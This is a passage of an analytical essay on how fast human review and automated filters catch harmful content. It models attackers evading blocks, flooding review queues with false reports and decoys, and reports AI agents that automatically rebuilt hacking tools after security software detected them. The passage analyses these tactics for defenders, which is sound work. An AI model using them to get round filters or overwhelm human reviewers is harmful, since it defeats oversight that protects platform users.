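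The service blocks 64% of the day's copies at upload. Finding one copy saves a reviewer the 92 hours it would have taken to read the 9,180 blocked copies at 100 an hour. Finding the first copy after one hour instead of six would raise the share blocked to 83%. The company can also use the rule to take down most of the 4,200 copies already online, but some people will have seen them by then.

This assumes that whoever runs the software never reacts. Suppose instead that they notice each new block and take a time A to get around it, after which the company needs a time D to find and block the next version. If they post at a steady rate and each rule blocks a share k of the copies it is aimed at, then in the long run

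$$\text{share blocked}=k\times\frac{A}{A+D}$$

With k at 90%, the results are as follows.

| Time the attacker needs to get around a block | Company needs 7 hours | Company needs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2% | 45% |
| 1 day | 70% | 89% |
| 2 weeks | 88% | 90% |

A human review process that takes seven hours does almost nothing against an attacker who needs ten minutes. Anthropic describes a group linked to Russian espionage that came close to automating this kind of evasion. The group used AI to check whether security products had detected its hacking tools, and AI agents then modified and rebuilt any that had been detected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. Evading a content filter may be easier or harder than evading security software.

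The bottom row of the table is the best case for human investigators. An attacker may be able to alter a file in seconds, but replacing a network of established accounts takes much longer. The operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report planned to build credible personas over time and keep backup accounts, which suggests they considered an established account worth protecting. An investigator who identifies the whole network, including the backups, forces them to start over. If the investigator finds only half, k is 50% and the other half keeps operating.

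Platforms can also train the next classifier on content that reviewers find, so that it recognises similar content that no hash would match. This takes longer than adding a hash, but it may cover variants that nobody has made yet. It works less well when there are very few examples, as was the case for Facebook with livestreamed attacks.

### Filling the queue with rubbish

People can also interfere with human review by giving reviewers too much to read. The user in OpenAI's February 2026 report claimed that operators had filed thousands of reports against the dissident Hui Bo's replies on X. The user also suggested that some false reports against other accounts included AI-generated screenshots. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the reports against Hui, but X had restricted his account by late November 2025.

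Suppose a team reads 1,000 user reports a day, 50 of which concern real harm. An attacker adds 4,000 false reports that look much like the others. The team can read only a fifth of the new total, so it sees about ten of the 50 real cases. The share of reports that concern real harm also falls, from 5% to 1%. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who tried to make as few errors as possible would catch about 16 real cases a day before the attack and about one after it. If the reviewer treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the daily catch would still fall from 38 to about four.

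Evaders could also fill the queue of flagged items with decoys, harmless items designed to trigger the filter, so that reviewers miss real violations. Rosen worried about this happening by accident. He wrote that if software flagged thousands of streamed video games as possible shootings, reviewers might miss a real one.

Grouping reports helps a lot if they all concern the same account. Software could turn 4,000 complaints about one dissident into a single case that a reviewer could handle in a few minutes. The reviewer shouldn't see the number of complaints at first, because it might influence them as a high filter score would. A flood of false reports can also give investigators a lead, since the accounts sending them probably belong to the same operation. False reports spread across thousands of different targets would be much harder to group.

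A company could respond by ignoring reports from new or unreliable accounts. This would save reviewers' time, but the company might also ignore the one viewer who has just created an account to report a real attack.

### When a late discovery still helps

The best argument for keeping people involved is that somebody has to recognise a new kind of harm before software can match it. Facebook's classifiers missed the video of the Christchurch attack, and the company removed it after the police alerted it. Hashes of the video then helped to block more copies than any team of reviewers could have handled.

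But those copies appeared after the gunman had attacked the mosques, and human review did nothing to stop him. People who think human review is too slow to matter can also argue that software will increasingly be the first to find unfamiliar harm. A language model can read every post as it arrives, and if it recognises such harm even moderately well, it could cut D from hours to minutes. Meta's plan to use AI against scams and drug sales seems to rest on a similar idea. If the model misses the same kinds of harm as the older filter, though, a person will still have to find them first.

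How much a delay matters depends on the harm, and for influence campaigns it often matters little. Most of the posts OpenAI found in its June 2026 investigation got little or no response. The Chinese operators in the February report recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit, fewer than 150 of which got over 300 shares or comments. An investigator who finds a campaign like that after three weeks and removes all of it has probably prevented most of the harm it would have done.

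Delay does more harm in fraud cases. The February report describes a romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. At that rate, a month's delay means hundreds more victims, though a late discovery still protects everyone the scammers would have approached next.

Some hacks are over before an investigation can start. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Finding the intruder's account the next day might protect other companies and make it possible to warn the victim, but it can't recover the stolen data.

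Once an attack is in progress, even an escalation that takes minutes may be too slow. In San Diego, police received a call about a runaway teenager two hours before the shooting. Over about an hour, they learned from his mother that he seemed suicidal and that several of her guns were missing. They used number-plate cameras to search for her car but didn't find him in time. A reviewer who spotted a threat in a chat at the same moment would probably have had less to tell them.

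If someone gets dangerous technical instructions from a chatbot by evading its filter, a reviewer who discovers the conversation a week later can ban the account and help block similar requests, but the user will still have the instructions.
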